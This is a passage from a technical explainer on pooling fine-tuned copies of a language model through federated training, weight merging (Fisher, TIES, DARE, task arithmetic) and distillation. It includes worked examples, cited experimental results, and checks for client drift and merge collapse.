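Fᵢ(θ) − gᵢ·θ + (α/2)·‖θ − θₜ‖²

where gᵢ is the copy's gradient at the end of its previous local training and α sets the strength of the penalty. The quadratic term is the same as in FedProx, and the linear term removes the bias. In the second example, copy 1's gradient at 0.8 is 0.8, so its loss becomes ½x² − 0.8x plus the penalty, which has its minimum at 0.8. Copy 2's modified loss has its minimum there too. A copy can then train to completion without drifting. The server also keeps a running correction, which disappears as training converges.

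The table gives the weight at which each method settles, with up-to-date control variates for SCAFFOLD and complete local training for FedDyn.

| Method | Unequal steps (optimum 0.5) | Unequal curvature (optimum 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.867 | 0.604 |
| FedProx, μ = 1 | 0.817 | 0.642 |
| FedNova | 0.394 | 0.604 |
| SCAFFOLD | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| FedDyn | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The last two methods need more resources than the table suggests. SCAFFOLD doubles the traffic, and each copy must store a control variate with one value per weight. For a model with ten billion weights at two bytes each, that adds 20 gigabytes per copy. *Latent Information Sharing for Accelerating Federated Learning* (Lee, Khazaei and colleagues, 2026) describes this overhead as a serious limit on large deployments. FedDyn sends only the model but also needs a stored gradient for each copy. The stored values go out of date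 if a copy rarely takes part. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, a method related to SCAFFOLD diverged when the number of local steps varied at random.

Even a perfect correction only restores the loss the developer specified. If training on the sales firm's data rewards telling customers whatever closes the sale, SCAFFOLD will give that habit the weight the developer assigned to the firm.

### What the original experiments found

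McMahan and colleagues divided 60,000 images of handwritten digits among 100 simulated phones, either at random or so that most phones had only two digits. A tenth of the phones took part in each round. Averaging a single gradient from each phone per round took 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on the random division and 483 on the uneven one. With FedAvg, when each phone made five passes over its own data per round in batches of ten, the random division took 20 rounds and the uneven one took 229. Local training thus reduced the number of rounds by a factor of 31 on the random division but only about two on the uneven one. Another FedAvg setting, with five large-batch steps per round, took 1,000 rounds on the uneven division, about twice as many as averaging single gradients.

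FedAvg had less trouble with text that was unevenly divided among devices. The same researchers gave each of 1,146 simulated devices the lines of one Shakespearean role and trained a small model to predict the next character. FedAvg took 41 rounds, while pooling single gradients took 3,906. They suggest that FedAvg did so well because some roles have many lines, which makes local training more valuable. But training on this text could stall or diverge when devices made very many passes over their data per round, so they propose reducing local training as a run progresses.

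Karimireddy and colleagues measured the effect of uneven data more systematically. They divided images of handwritten characters among 100 copies, of which 20 took part in each round, and trained a simple linear classifier. In one condition, they sorted all the images by character before dividing them. In the other, they drew 10% of each copy's data at random and sorted the rest. The table shows how many rounds each method took to reach 50% accuracy. With one gradient per round, training took 317 rounds on the sorted data and 365 on the partly mixed data.

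| Passes per round | FedAvg, sorted | SCAFFOLD, sorted | FedAvg, 10% mixed | SCAFFOLD, 10% mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 258 | 77 | 74 | 62 |
| 5 | 428 | 152 | 34 | 20 |
| 10 | 711 | 286 | 25 | 16 |
| 20 | over 1,000 | 266 | 18 | 11 |

On sorted data, more local training made FedAvg slower. With 10% of the data mixed, it made FedAvg faster, and the choice of algorithm mattered much less. This suggests that the developer with twenty copies could add a sample of the base model's own training data to each copy's local data as a simple precaution. FedProx did badly in this experiment and never reached the target within 1,000 rounds on the sorted data. However, Karimireddy and colleagues kept its penalty fixed and say that tuning it could help.

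Li and colleagues had reported much better results for FedProx, which raised test accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points over FedAvg in their most uneven settings. In their simulations, up to 90% of the chosen devices were too slow to finish a round. FedAvg discarded these devices' work, while FedProx used whatever they had completed, so part of the gain came from keeping their data rather than from the penalty.

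To test FedNova, Wang and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 images, which show ten kinds of object, so unevenly among 16 copies that two passes over the local data took between 16 and 408 steps. After 100 rounds, FedAvg reached 60.7% accuracy and FedNova 66.3%. When the number of passes also varied at random, FedAvg reached 64.2% and FedNova 73.2%. Adding SCAFFOLD's correction raised both methods to 74.7%, so normalising the updates, as FedNova does, gave no further gain in that case.

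Acar and colleagues compared how much data each method had to transmit to reach 80.7% accuracy on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 images. Measured in multiples of what FedAvg sends per round, the totals were 232 for FedDyn, 594 for SCAFFOLD, 863 for FedAvg and 930 for FedProx. SCAFFOLD sends twice as much per round as FedAvg, so it took about 297 rounds, and most of FedDyn's advantage over it came from sending less per round.

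Drift did not always reduce accuracy. On a small neural network with sorted data, Karimireddy and colleagues found that FedAvg reached 78.7% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for one gradient per round and 80.1% for SCAFFOLD. McMahan and colleagues found that FedAvg ended with slightly higher accuracy than one gradient per round, and suggested that averaging reduces overfitting. A developer who cares only about accuracy may therefore accept some drift. But these tests had one correct answer per image, so they could not measure whether averaging had shifted a model's balance between caution and speed.

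### Pretrained models and rare synchronisation

The twenty copies start from a capable model rather than random weights, which should limit drift. *OvA-LP* (Park, Yeo and Lee, 2025) tested this with a pretrained image model. It froze the part that turns an image into features and trained only the final classifier, on 100 object types divided very unevenly among 100 copies. Pretraining had already grouped images of the same type together, which left the copies less room to drift apart.

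With freezing alone and an ordinary classifier, the pooled model kept only 56.3% of the accuracy it reached when the data were evenly divided. An ordinary classifier uses a *softmax*, which makes the probabilities of all the types sum to one, so training a copy on an image of a dog lowers the probability of every other type, including those the copy never sees. Replacing this classifier with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each type raised the figure to 95.4%, and training in two stages raised it to 95.9%. Two earlier fine-tuning methods kept 10.1% and 34.5%, though they used smaller pretrained models.

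A language model also uses a softmax, over its vocabulary. Replacing it with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each word would no longer give the model one set of probabilities for the next word, so its copies remain exposed to this cause of drift. If a copy never sees a certain kind of answer during the month, ordinary training will tend to make that kind of answer less likely.

A good starting point also doesn't change where a long training run ends. In the first payments example, training that starts at the joint optimum still settles at 0.867. Starting weights matter more in large networks because these have many good solutions, but the safest way to benefit from pretraining is to keep the total change in the weights small.

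*FedFrozen* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) freezes part of the network later in training. Language models use *attention*, in which query and key weights determine which parts of a text influence each other, and value weights determine what information passes between them. The copies first train all these weights together. The server then freezes the query and key weights, and the copies train only the value weights. For a simplified form of attention, Du and colleagues prove that this second stage is a much easier optimisation problem. Freezing too early preserves a poor pattern of attention, while a longer first stage gives the copies more time to drift.

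The best-known method for language models is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each worker takes hundreds of steps with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by its recent size. The server then averages the workers' updates and applies the average as if it were a gradient, using momentum so that earlier rounds also influence the current one. In the original experiments, eight workers that synchronised every 500 steps produced a model as good as one trained by workers that synchronised at every step. This also held when each worker trained on a different cluster of web text.

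That result is encouraging about communication but is weaker evidence about objectives, because every worker was predicting web text and no client was rewarding any of them for something else. DiLoCo's momentum can't correct drift either. It changes how fast the shared weights move, but they still settle where the average update is zero. With plain gradient steps on the workers, the second payments example would again settle at 0.604.

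Adam adds a bias of its own. Its first step moves each weight by about the learning rate, however large the gradient is. Suppose the second example has reached *x* = 0.6 and each copy takes one fresh Adam step. Copy 1 moves down by 0.1 and copy 2 up by 0.1, so the average stays at 0.6 although the optimum is 0.8. Taking one step per round is therefore exact only for plain gradient steps. A developer who can synchronise at every step should average the gradients first and then apply Adam to the average. Wang and colleagues left adaptive optimisers such as Adam to future work, so their guarantees for FedNova don't cover this case.

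### Averaging low-rank adapters

Copies of a large model often train only a small addition to it. A *low-rank adapter*, or LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W, so each copy sends 1/128 as much as it would if it sent all of W.

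Averaging the copies' B matrices and A matrices separately generally does not give the average of their products, which is what pooling needs because the model uses the product of B and A. Suppose B and A are single numbers, with values (1, 1) in copy 1 and (−1, −1) in copy 2. Both products are 1, so the copies have learned the same change, but each factor averages to 0 and the pooled adapter has no effect.

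With equal weights, and B̄ and Ā for the averages, the error is

(1/n)·[(B₁ − B̄)(A₁ − Ā) + … + (Bₙ − B̄)(Aₙ − Ā)]

The error is zero if either factor is the same in every copy. Copies that start each round with the same adapter and train briefly stay close together, so the error may be small. It tends to grow with longer local training and more varied data, which also increase client drift. It can be severe for adapters that began from different random values.

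The simplest fix is to freeze A at the same value in every copy and train only B. The average of the products is then exactly B̄A. But freezing A limits what the copies can learn, since A determines which features of the input the adapter can respond to. Training B in one round and A in the next, with the other factor frozen and shared, relaxes that limit and keeps each average exact.

If the copies train both factors, the server can multiply them first and average the products. The result is correct but usually no longer fits in an adapter of the original size, because the average of twenty rank-16 products can have rank 320. The developer can add it directly to W, or keep it as one larger adapter by placing the B matrices side by side, stacking the A matrices and dividing their product by twenty. In the small example, averaging the products gives the correct value, (1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1))/2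 = 1.

The server can also compress the average back to rank 16 with a *singular value decomposition*, which finds the closest matrix of that rank by keeping the 16 largest components and discarding the rest. Something that only the hospital's copy learned enters the average at one twentieth of its strength, so compression may remove it while preserving a habit that many copies share. None of these fixes removes client drift, because they calculate the average correctly without changing what each copy moved towards.

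### Detecting drift during a run

Early in a run, the developer can use the training log to check whether the copies' effective weights differ from the intended ones. Under FedAvg with small, plain gradient steps, a copy's effective weight is approximately its share pᵢ times its number of steps, rescaled so that all the weights sum to one.

Unequal curvature doesn't appear in the log, but a direct check can reveal it. Every few rounds, each copy computes its gradient at the shared weights without taking any steps, and the server averages these gradients, weighting them by the shares pᵢ. At an optimum of the stated loss, this average is zero. When the second payments example settles at 0.604, the average update is zero but the average gradient is −0.49, so the stated loss would still fall if *x* rose. In a real run, a large average gradient while the shared weights barely move suggests that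 training has settled in the wrong place. If the stated loss starts to fall again after a switch to one plain gradient step per round, that confirms it.

Li and colleagues measure how much the copies disagree, by comparing the typical size of their gradients with the size of the average gradient:

B(θ) = √[(p₁‖∇F₁(θ)‖² + … + pₙ‖∇Fₙ(θ)‖²) / ‖∇F(θ)‖²]

B is 1 when all the copies have the same gradient, and about 2.4 where the second example settles. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training converged better when B was lower. But B also rises towards infinity as training approaches a joint optimum where the copies still disagree, because the average gradient approaches zero. A high value late in a run can therefore be a good sign.

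In *SpecGradFilter*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure disagreement by the variance of the copies' gradients around their average, which doesn't have this problem. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and measured the variance at four points in each run. It was 2.55 times as high when the data was divided very unevenly among the copies as when it was divided almost evenly. Much of the disagreement was therefore present even when the copies had similar data, so a developer needs a baseline, such as the variance between gradients from random samples of one copy's data.

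Yuan and colleagues also found that the disagreement was concentrated in the lowest frequencies of the gradients. They treated each layer's gradient as a signal and separated it into ten frequency bands. The lowest band contained 71.6% of the variance with very uneven data and 50.8% with nearly even data. Their method removes some of the lowest frequencies during local training, which improved accuracy in their tests. This is risky for copies with different jobs, because they may disagree precisely where one has learned something the others haven't.

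Losses are easier to interpret than gradients. The developer can ask each organisation to report the shared model's loss on data its copy did not train on. In the first payments example, copy 1's loss rises from 0.125 to 0.376 while copy 2's falls from 0.125 to 0.009, which shows that the drift has made the shared model worse for copy 1's organisation.

These measurements all compare the copies with one another or with the stated loss, so they would not reveal a bad habit that all twenty organisations reward. To detect that habit, the developer has to compare the shared model's behaviour with the base model's on a fixed set of questions that no copy trained on.

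## Merging copies after separate fine-tuning

The developer may instead let all twenty copies train separately for the month and merge them once at the end, so no later round of training can correct a bad average. A single merge loses nothing in one idealised case, which provides a standard for judging the methods used on real networks.

### When a merge loses nothing

We can treat the best value of one weight as an unknown quantity. Before the month begins, the developer's uncertainty about it is a normal (Gaussian) distribution centred on the base model's weight. The *precision* of such a distribution is one divided by its variance, so high precision means little doubt. After training, copy *i* has a posterior with mean mᵢ and precision τᵢ. If the copies' data are independent given the weights, the multiplicative pool is the right way to combine the posteriors. It multiplies them together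 and divides by the prior once for every copy after the first.

The logarithm of a Gaussian density is −½τ(x − m)² plus a constant, so multiplying densities amounts to adding quadratic functions. With *n* copies and a prior of mean m₀ and precision τ₀, the pooled distribution is also Gaussian, with

τ = τ₁ + … + τₙ − (n − 1)τ₀

m = [τ₁m₁ + … + τₙmₙ − (n − 1)τ₀m₀]/τ

Suppose the prior has mean 0 and precision 1. Copy A ends the month at 0.8 with precision 5, and copy B at −0.5 with precision 2. The pooled precision is 5 + 2 − 1 = 6, and the pooled mean is (5 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.5)/6 = 0.5. Without the prior, A's data give an estimate of 1 with precision 4, and B's data give −1 with precision 1. A single model trained on both sets of data from the same prior would therefore also end at (4 × 1 − 1 × 1)/6 = 0.5.

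The plain average of the two copies is 0.15, because it gives B as much influence as A. Adding both updates to the base model gives 0.3. No fixed multiple of the updates is right in general. If the two copies had agreed, each ending at 0.5 with precision 2, the exact merge would be 0.67, the average would be 0.5 and the sum would be 1. The average is too small because the prior pulled each copy toward the base model separately, when it should pull on the combined evidence only once. The sum is too large because it leaves out that pull entirely.

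"Exact" means only that the merge matches joint training on everyone's data. If copy A belongs to the sales firm, a month of consistent data will give copy A's bad habit a high precision, and the exact merge will keep much of that habit.

### Estimating the precisions

Ordinary training produces weights but no precisions. These are commonly estimated with the *Laplace approximation*, which treats the posterior as a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with the curvature of the loss there as its precision. For a model with ten billion weights, the full precision matrix would have 10²⁰ entries, so most methods keep only its diagonal and so treat the weights as independent.

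Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, estimate the diagonal with the *Fisher information*, the average squared gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to an output. *Fisher merging* then sets each weight to

θ = (F₁θ₁ + … + Fₙθₙ)/(F₁ + … + Fₙ)

where Fᵢ is copy *i*'s Fisher information for that weight. Plain averaging is the special case in which all the Fᵢ are equal. In the example, the Fishers measure only the data, so they are 4 and 1 and the result is 0.54. Using the full precisions of 5 and 2 gives 0.43, because the prior then counts twice.

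Averaging the squared gradients over examples also removes information about how much data each copy learned from. If A had learned from four examples and B from one, with each example adding a precision of 1, both Fishers would be 1 and the merge would return to 0.15. Matena and Raffel allow an extra weight for each copy, which can restore the difference. *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching* (Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues, 2023) found that summing the squared gradients usually worked better than averaging them, though averaging could help on small datasets.

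Their own method also accounts for the base model. They show that the error made by adding up the updates comes from *gradient mismatch*, the difference between the gradient of each copy's loss at the jointly trained weights and at the copy's own weights. In the example, the gradient of A's data loss is −2 at the joint optimum and −0.8 at A's own weight, a difference of −1.2. For B the two gradients are 1.5 and 0.5, a difference of 1. The differences sum to −0.2, and the sum of updates does fall 0.2 short of the exact merge. Approximating each gradient by a straight line removes the mismatch and gives

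θ = θ₀ + [(H₀ + H₁)Δ₁ + … + (H₀ + Hₙ)Δₙ]/(H₀ + H₁ + … + Hₙ)

where H₀ is the prior's precision and Hᵢ is the curvature of copy *i*'s data loss. This gives (5 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.5)/6 = 0.5, the exact answer. In a real network the straight line is only an approximation, and it gets worse as the copies move further apart.

Daheim and colleagues tested gradient matching on a small language model that classified the sentiment of reviews, merging in copies trained on four further datasets. Average accuracy was 91.8% for summing the updates, 94.1% for plain averaging, 94.5% for gradient matching and 95.0% for joint training. Gradient matching recovered almost half of the accuracy that averaging lost relative to joint training, but that loss was only 0.9 points on these closely related tasks.

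### Posterior pooling over several rounds

Two federated methods estimate posteriors during training. *Federated Learning via Posterior Averaging* (Al-Shedivat, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2020) has each copy keep taking gradient steps around its local optimum, and estimates the copy's uncertainty from the spread of the weights it visits. The method assumes a uniform prior, under which the product of the local posteriors is exactly the posterior for all the data. In the example this gives 0.6, because the prior no longer pulls the weight towards the base model. Federated averaging with many local steps is the special case in which every copy has the same precision, and it would give 0. As with pooled beliefs, a uniform prior suits copies of one base model poorly.

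*Federated Generalised Variational Inference* (Mildner, Hamelijnck and colleagues, 2025) keeps the prior. In each round, a copy removes its own earlier contribution from the shared posterior, updates the remainder on its data and sends back the change, multiplied by a damping factor. If the server uses the usual measure of divergence from the prior and the damping factors sum to one, its new posterior is a geometric pool of the copies' posteriors. With factors of one half, the posterior in the example has a mean of 0.43 and a precision of 3.5 after the first round, and 0.47 and 4.75 after the second. Further rounds approach the exact values of 0.5 and 6. With the ordinary likelihood, each round adds half of the evidence still missing, so the successive geometric pools converge to the multiplicative pool.

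A developer who merges only once stops after the first of those rounds. The same caution applies to several Bayesian federated methods that multiply posteriors. *Information-Geometric Barycenters for Bayesian Federated Learning* (Jamoussi, Serra and colleagues, 2024) points out that a product with normalised weights is a geometric mean. Its precision is an average of the copies' precisions, so the product understates how much the copies have learned together.

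| Rule | Merged weight in the example | Reason for any error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact merge | 0.5 | None |
| Plain average | 0.15 | Treats the copies as equally informative |
| Sum of updates | 0.3 | Ignores gradient mismatch |
| Fisher merging, data only | 0.54 | Ignores the base model |
| Product of posteriors, prior not divided out | 0.43 | Counts the prior twice |
| Gradient matching | 0.5 | None when the losses are quadratic |
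| One damped step, factors of one half | 0.43 | Includes only half of the new evidence |

*Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces* (Tam, Bansal and Raffel, 2023) expresses plain averaging and Fisher merging in one formula, a weighted average in which each copy's weight is a matrix. The formula also covers RegMean, which merges one layer at a time and computes its matrices from that layer's inputs. Under RegMean, each copy has the most influence in the directions in which its own inputs varied most.

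These methods need gradients or data from each organisation. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Fishers for Free?* that this is why the popular merging library mergekit doesn't include Fisher merging. They propose replacing the Fisher information with the running average of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already stores for every weight. This performed about as well as the Fisher information in six tests of different uses. The developer would only have to ask each organisation to send these averages along with the weights.

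### Rules that need only the weights

Most people who merge language models use simpler rules. A *model soup* is a plain average of several fine-tuned models. Wortsman and colleagues introduced it in 2022 for models trained on the same task with different settings, to cancel out chance effects of training. A *greedy soup* adds models one at a time and keeps each only if the merged model's score on held-out data improves.

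*Task arithmetic*, from Ilharco and colleagues, adds up the updates and multiplies the total by a number λ, which the developer chooses by testing several values:

θ = θ₀ + λ(Δ₁ + … + Δₙ)

Setting λ to 1/n gives the plain average. In the example, λ = 5/3 gives the exact merge of 0.5. If the copies have the same means but swapped precisions for another weight, the exact merge there is −0.15, which requires λ = −0.5. No single λ gives the exact merge for both weights, so tuning λ finds a compromise across billions of weights.

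*TIES* tries to reduce conflict between the updates. It has three steps:

1. Trim: in each update, keep only the largest changes (often the top 20%) and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the positive changes and the negative changes across the copies, and choose the sign with the larger total.
3. Merge: average only the changes that have the chosen sign, then scale the result as in task arithmetic.

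In the two-copy example, if both changes survive trimming, TIES chooses the positive sign because 0.8 exceeds 0.5, and it returns copy A's value of 0.8. With more copies, this can have a large effect on objectives, because a rule designed to stop copies from diluting each other's skills also stops them from diluting each other's bad habits. Suppose the sales firm's copy raises a weight by 0.8 and the other nineteen each lower it by 0.04. The plain average is an increase of 0.002. Under TIES, the positive total of 0.8 exceeds the negative total of 0.76, so the sales copy alone determines the merged change, which is 0.8 before scaling.

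*DARE* takes the changes that fine-tuning made to a copy's weights, drops each one at random with probability p, and divides the remaining changes by 1 − p. At p = 0.9, a change of 0.8 becomes 8 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so its expected value stays the same. The developer then combines the resulting updates by task arithmetic or TIES. Two copies' updates are now less likely to change the same weight, but at p = 0.9 the remaining changes are ten times as large, which is safe only if the original changes were small.

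*Dynamic Fisher-weighted Model Merging via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares these rules on two older language models, T5-base and T5-large, each fine-tuned separately on six tasks. It tunes λ on validation data.

| Method | T5-base, average accuracy | T5-large, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 67.6% | 62.5% |
| Fisher merging | 72.6% | 69.9% |
| TIES | 72.1% | 80.2% |
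| Task arithmetic | 73.6% | 81.9% |
| DARE | 73.7% | 81.6% |
| Joint training on all six tasks | 81.7% | 88.3% |

Fisher merging has a stronger theoretical basis than scaling by a single well-chosen λ, but it did worse, by 12 points on the larger model. One likely reason is that its result is always an average of the copies' weights, so it can't move further from the base model when the copies' updates support each other. Lee, Liu and colleagues' own method combines Fisher weights with a tuned scale for each copy, and it reached 78.1% on T5-base, 3.6 points below joint training.

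### Why the copies must stay in one region

All of these rules assume that weights between good models are also good. Two models have *linear mode connectivity* if the loss stays low all along the straight line between their weights. The *loss barrier* is the extra loss at the worst point on that line. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a bound for the midpoint:

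L(midpoint) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)] ≤ (K/8)·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where K limits how sharply the loss can curve. Doubling the distance between two copies makes the worst case four times as bad. This is why a shared starting point helps: fine-tuning usually moves weights only a short way, so two copies of the same base model remain close together.

Networks trained from different random starting points have a further problem. The hidden units in a layer can appear in any order without changing what the network computes, provided that their connections move with them. This is *permutation symmetry*. Consider a network with two hidden units that computes

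f(x) = v₁·max(0, w₁x) + v₂·max(0, w₂x)

With w₁ = v₁ = 1 and w₂ = v₂ = −1, the output is always x. Swapping the two units doesn't change the output, but averaging the original weights with the swapped ones makes every weight zero, so the merged network always outputs 0. Some methods match up the units before averaging, though the matched networks can still have incompatible activations. The twenty copies don't need matching because fine-tuning from one base model largely preserves each unit's role, but a model from another supplier would need it.

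Copies within one low-loss region can still interfere with each other. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) measures *interference* as the variance of the copies' updates at each weight. This equals the average squared update minus the square of the average update, so it is the part of the changes that averaging removes. For updates of 0.8 and −0.5, the mean square is 0.445 and the squared mean is 0.0225, so averaging removes 95% of the mean square.

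If the hospital's copy moves a weight by 1 and the other nineteen leave it unchanged, averaging again removes 95% of the change. Unlike in the two-copy case, no other copy moved the weight in the opposite direction, and the change may hold something that only the hospital's copy has learned. Lee, Eo and colleagues therefore distinguish *cancellation*, in which copies make comparable changes in opposite directions, from *dispersion*, which includes changes made by one copy alone.

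### How many copies, and how large a model

The broadest evidence on numbers comes from Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They trained specialists in nine areas of mathematics, science and programming, at seven model sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, and evaluated 10,866 merges. For *k* merged copies, the expected loss followed

L(k) = L∞ + A/(k + b)

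where L∞ is a floor that depends on the model's size, and A and b are fitted constants. The reason for this shape is that averaging *k* updates shrinks their random differences in proportion to 1/k, and near the average update the loss rises roughly in proportion to the variance that remains.

Merging five copies gave about 85% of the improvement from merging nine, and merging six gave 90%. If the same curve continued to twenty copies, the last eleven would add only about 11% of what the first nine gained. This is an extrapolation, because the main experiments stopped at nine copies, though one further test on a three-billion-weight model used specialists from sixteen domains. Losses measured with one, two and four copies were enough to predict the rest of the curve, so a developer can estimate the benefit of more copies before merging them all.

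The curve averages over tasks and random choices of copies, so it doesn't show that each organisation's learning survives. The average loss may improve even if merging dilutes away something that only one copy learned. Benchmark scores also levelled off sooner than the loss, at about three copies for two Llama models.

Larger models gave better merges. With nine copies, the average loss fell from 0.739 at 0.5 billion weights to 0.430 at 32 billion. Most of this drop would be expected from larger models anyway, and A, which governs how much the number of copies matters, fell only slightly or not at all. At 32 billion weights, the choice between averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE changed the loss by no more than about 2% once there were eight copies.

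### How long to train before merging

Fine-tuning copies for longer can improve each copy but make the merged model worse. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned separate copies of an image model on eight tasks and of T5-base on seven, then merged the copies after different numbers of steps. Between 256 and 2,048 steps, the image copies' own accuracy rose from 88.4% to 90.0%, but models merged by task arithmetic, TIES and DARE lost about 3 points. The T5 copies improved from 78.2% to 81.9% over the same steps, while their TIES merge lost 4.5 points and their DARE merge lost 4.6. Unlike these methods, plain averaging didn't get worse with more steps, but it performed poorly throughout.

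They trace the loss to memorisation. Late in training, most of the change in the weights comes from a few difficult examples that each copy has to learn individually. Merging mostly destroys what the copies learned from these examples, while what they learned from easy ones survives. This could be serious for the twenty organisations, because a rare drug interaction or an unusual fraud may be exactly what the developer wanted to collect.

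Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, found a partly contrary result. They trained low-rank adapters in five domains for Qwen 3.5 models of 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights, continuing up to five times past each adapter's lowest validation loss. Merges made by plain averaging had lost 14 to 23 points by the end of training. TIES merges did best with overtrained adapters, scoring 2.5 to 8.7 points higher than merges made at the validation optimum. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler suggest that the trimming and sign election steps in TIES remove the noise that overtraining adds.

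The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Kozodoi and colleagues used larger and newer models, higher-rank adapters and a constant learning rate. Neither result justifies a universal number of steps. It is sensible to save each copy's weights several times during the month and try merging checkpoints from different dates, since an early checkpoint may contribute more to the merge than the finished copy.

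The loss barrier between pairs of adapters grew steadily with training but stayed below 0.35. Kozodoi and colleagues call this moderate, and it suggests that the adapters remained in one region. But it isn't negligible, because a rise of 0.35 in the average log loss reduces the typical probability of the correct next token by about 30%.

### Predicting a collapse from the weights

A merged model can perform worse than both the specialists it combines and their shared base model. Lee, Eo and colleagues merged a mathematics specialist and a programming specialist, both built from Qwen2.5-7B. The base model averaged 68.0% on six benchmarks and the specialists 61.5% and 64.8%, but the merged model averaged only 49.5%. That merge added half of the specialists' average update to the base model, and adding all of it reduced the score to 28.8%.

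They propose a score that the developer can calculate before merging, in about two minutes on an ordinary processor for a model of seven billion weights:

score = c·√(I/K)

Here, I is the average interference in the network's feed-forward layers, K is the number of copies, and c is the fraction of the average update that the developer adds. The score estimates how much random disturbance a merge adds to the base model. Of 22 merges across four model families, seven were destructive. A threshold of 0.0019 flagged five of the seven and none of the fifteen harmless merges. Lee, Eo and colleagues predicted fourteen of the outcomes in advance, twelve of them correctly.

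One of the two failures that the score missed was a merge of a programming specialist with its own instruction-tuned version, which scored 39.3% against the base model's 68.1%. The two updates were nearly the same, so their variance was low, but both models were probably far from the base model, and the merge went only about halfway from the base model to them. A score based on disagreement between updates can't detect that kind of failure. The overall size of the updates separated destructive from harmless merges about as well as their variance did, which suggests that distance from the base model explained much of the difference.

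This may also explain an apparent conflict with *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026), which found that some combinations of tasks collapse under every merging method. Conflict between weights hardly predicted which combinations would collapse, and incompatibility between the models' internal representations predicted it much better. Lee, Eo and colleagues likewise found that disagreement about signs was a misleading guide. A developer should therefore measure how far the copies have moved and compare their internal activations, rather than count conflicting signs.

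Longer training increases the distance. Lee, Eo and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-weight model, one on Japanese web pages and the other on biomedical abstracts. The distance score grew roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens, and merging the copies was still harmless after a billion tokens each. At that learning rate, the trend would have crossed the threshold at around 7.5 billion tokens. Training for up to another billion tokens at five times the learning rate made both copies better in their own fields, but their merge then scored 20.3 points below the base model.

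Organisations that fine-tune lightly for a month are unlikely to go that far. But a merge that does no harm can also fail to improve the model. By default, Lee, Eo and colleagues added 1/K of the average update, where K is the number of copies, so their merge of eight copies added each update at 1/64 of its strength. The merged model scored 68.0%, and the base model scored 68.1%.

Their repair for destructive merges, *PRISM*, has a similar limit. It averages the updates, then reduces the size of every change by a threshold based on the interference and discards any change smaller than the threshold. This raised the mathematics and programming merge's score from 49.5% to 67.8%, while keeping about 0.1% of the changes and 2.2% of the average update's overall size. Shrinking the whole average to the same size gave 68.1%. PRISM beat the base model on four programming tests, so it kept something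 useful, but on a set of hard mathematics problems it scored 30.2%, compared with 53.6% for the mathematics specialist.

### When to stop merging

A model damaged by merging can still do nearly as well as the originals on multiple-choice tests. The unrepaired merge of the two Qwen specialists scored 47.0% on a multiple-choice science test, only about two points below either specialist. On school mathematics problems that require a written solution, it scored 22.0%, while both specialists scored above 80%. Small errors accumulate over a long answer, so the developer should test merged models on whole letters, calculations and programs.

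After comparing the weights, the check that takes the least compute is to move each copy's weights halfway back to the base model's and measure the loss. If the loss is higher at the halfway point than at both ends, that copy has left the region in which averaging works, and the developer should use an earlier checkpoint or exclude the copy. The same test on pairs of copies shows which ones are incompatible. The developer can then merge one, two and four copies to estimate the value of adding more, and compare each merge with the base model on every organisation's held-out tasks. The developer has to test refusals separately, since a merge can lose its safety training while keeping its abilities.

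Adding copies is no longer worthwhile when the expected gain is smaller than the noise in the tests, or when the newest copy's gain makes the merged model worse for another organisation. If the merged model avoids damage only at a scale so small that it behaves like the base model, another merging rule is unlikely to help much. The developer then needs to train further, either in synchronised rounds or on text written by the copies.

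## Training one model on the copies' outputs

A developer can also leave the copies' weights alone and train a student model to reproduce the copies' outputs. This is called *distillation*, and the copies are the teachers. The student is usually a fresh instance of the base model, so the developer still ends up with one model of the original size. Distillation doesn't average the teachers' weights, so loss barriers and cancelling updates no longer matter. But the copies still disagree, and the student can absorb a teacher's objectives from text unrelated to those objectives.

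### Choosing a pool for every word

At each position in a text, every teacher assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the developer has to combine these distributions. A *mixture* of the teachers is a linear pool. A *product of experts* multiplies the teachers' probabilities and rescales the result. It is a geometric pool if the developer raises each teacher's probabilities to an exponent and the exponents sum to one, and a multiplicative pool if every exponent is one and the developer divides out the base model's probabilities.

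Suppose the copies are predicting the next word in a discharge letter about an antibiotic, after "Take each tablet with". The hospital's copy has learned that milk stops the body absorbing this drug, so it gives "milk" a very low probability. The retailer's copy has mostly written about vitamins and gives "milk" a high probability.

| | milk | water | food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
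| Hospital's copy | 0.001 | 0.800 | 0.199 |
| Retailer's copy | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Linear pool | 0.300 | 0.550 | 0.150 |
| Geometric pool | 0.037 | 0.747 | 0.215 |
| Multiplicative pool | 0.003 | 0.825 | 0.171 |

A student that learned the mixture would recommend milk in three letters out of ten. Under both products, the hospital's copy can nearly rule out the word by giving it a low probability. That is the right result in this case because the low probability reflects knowledge.

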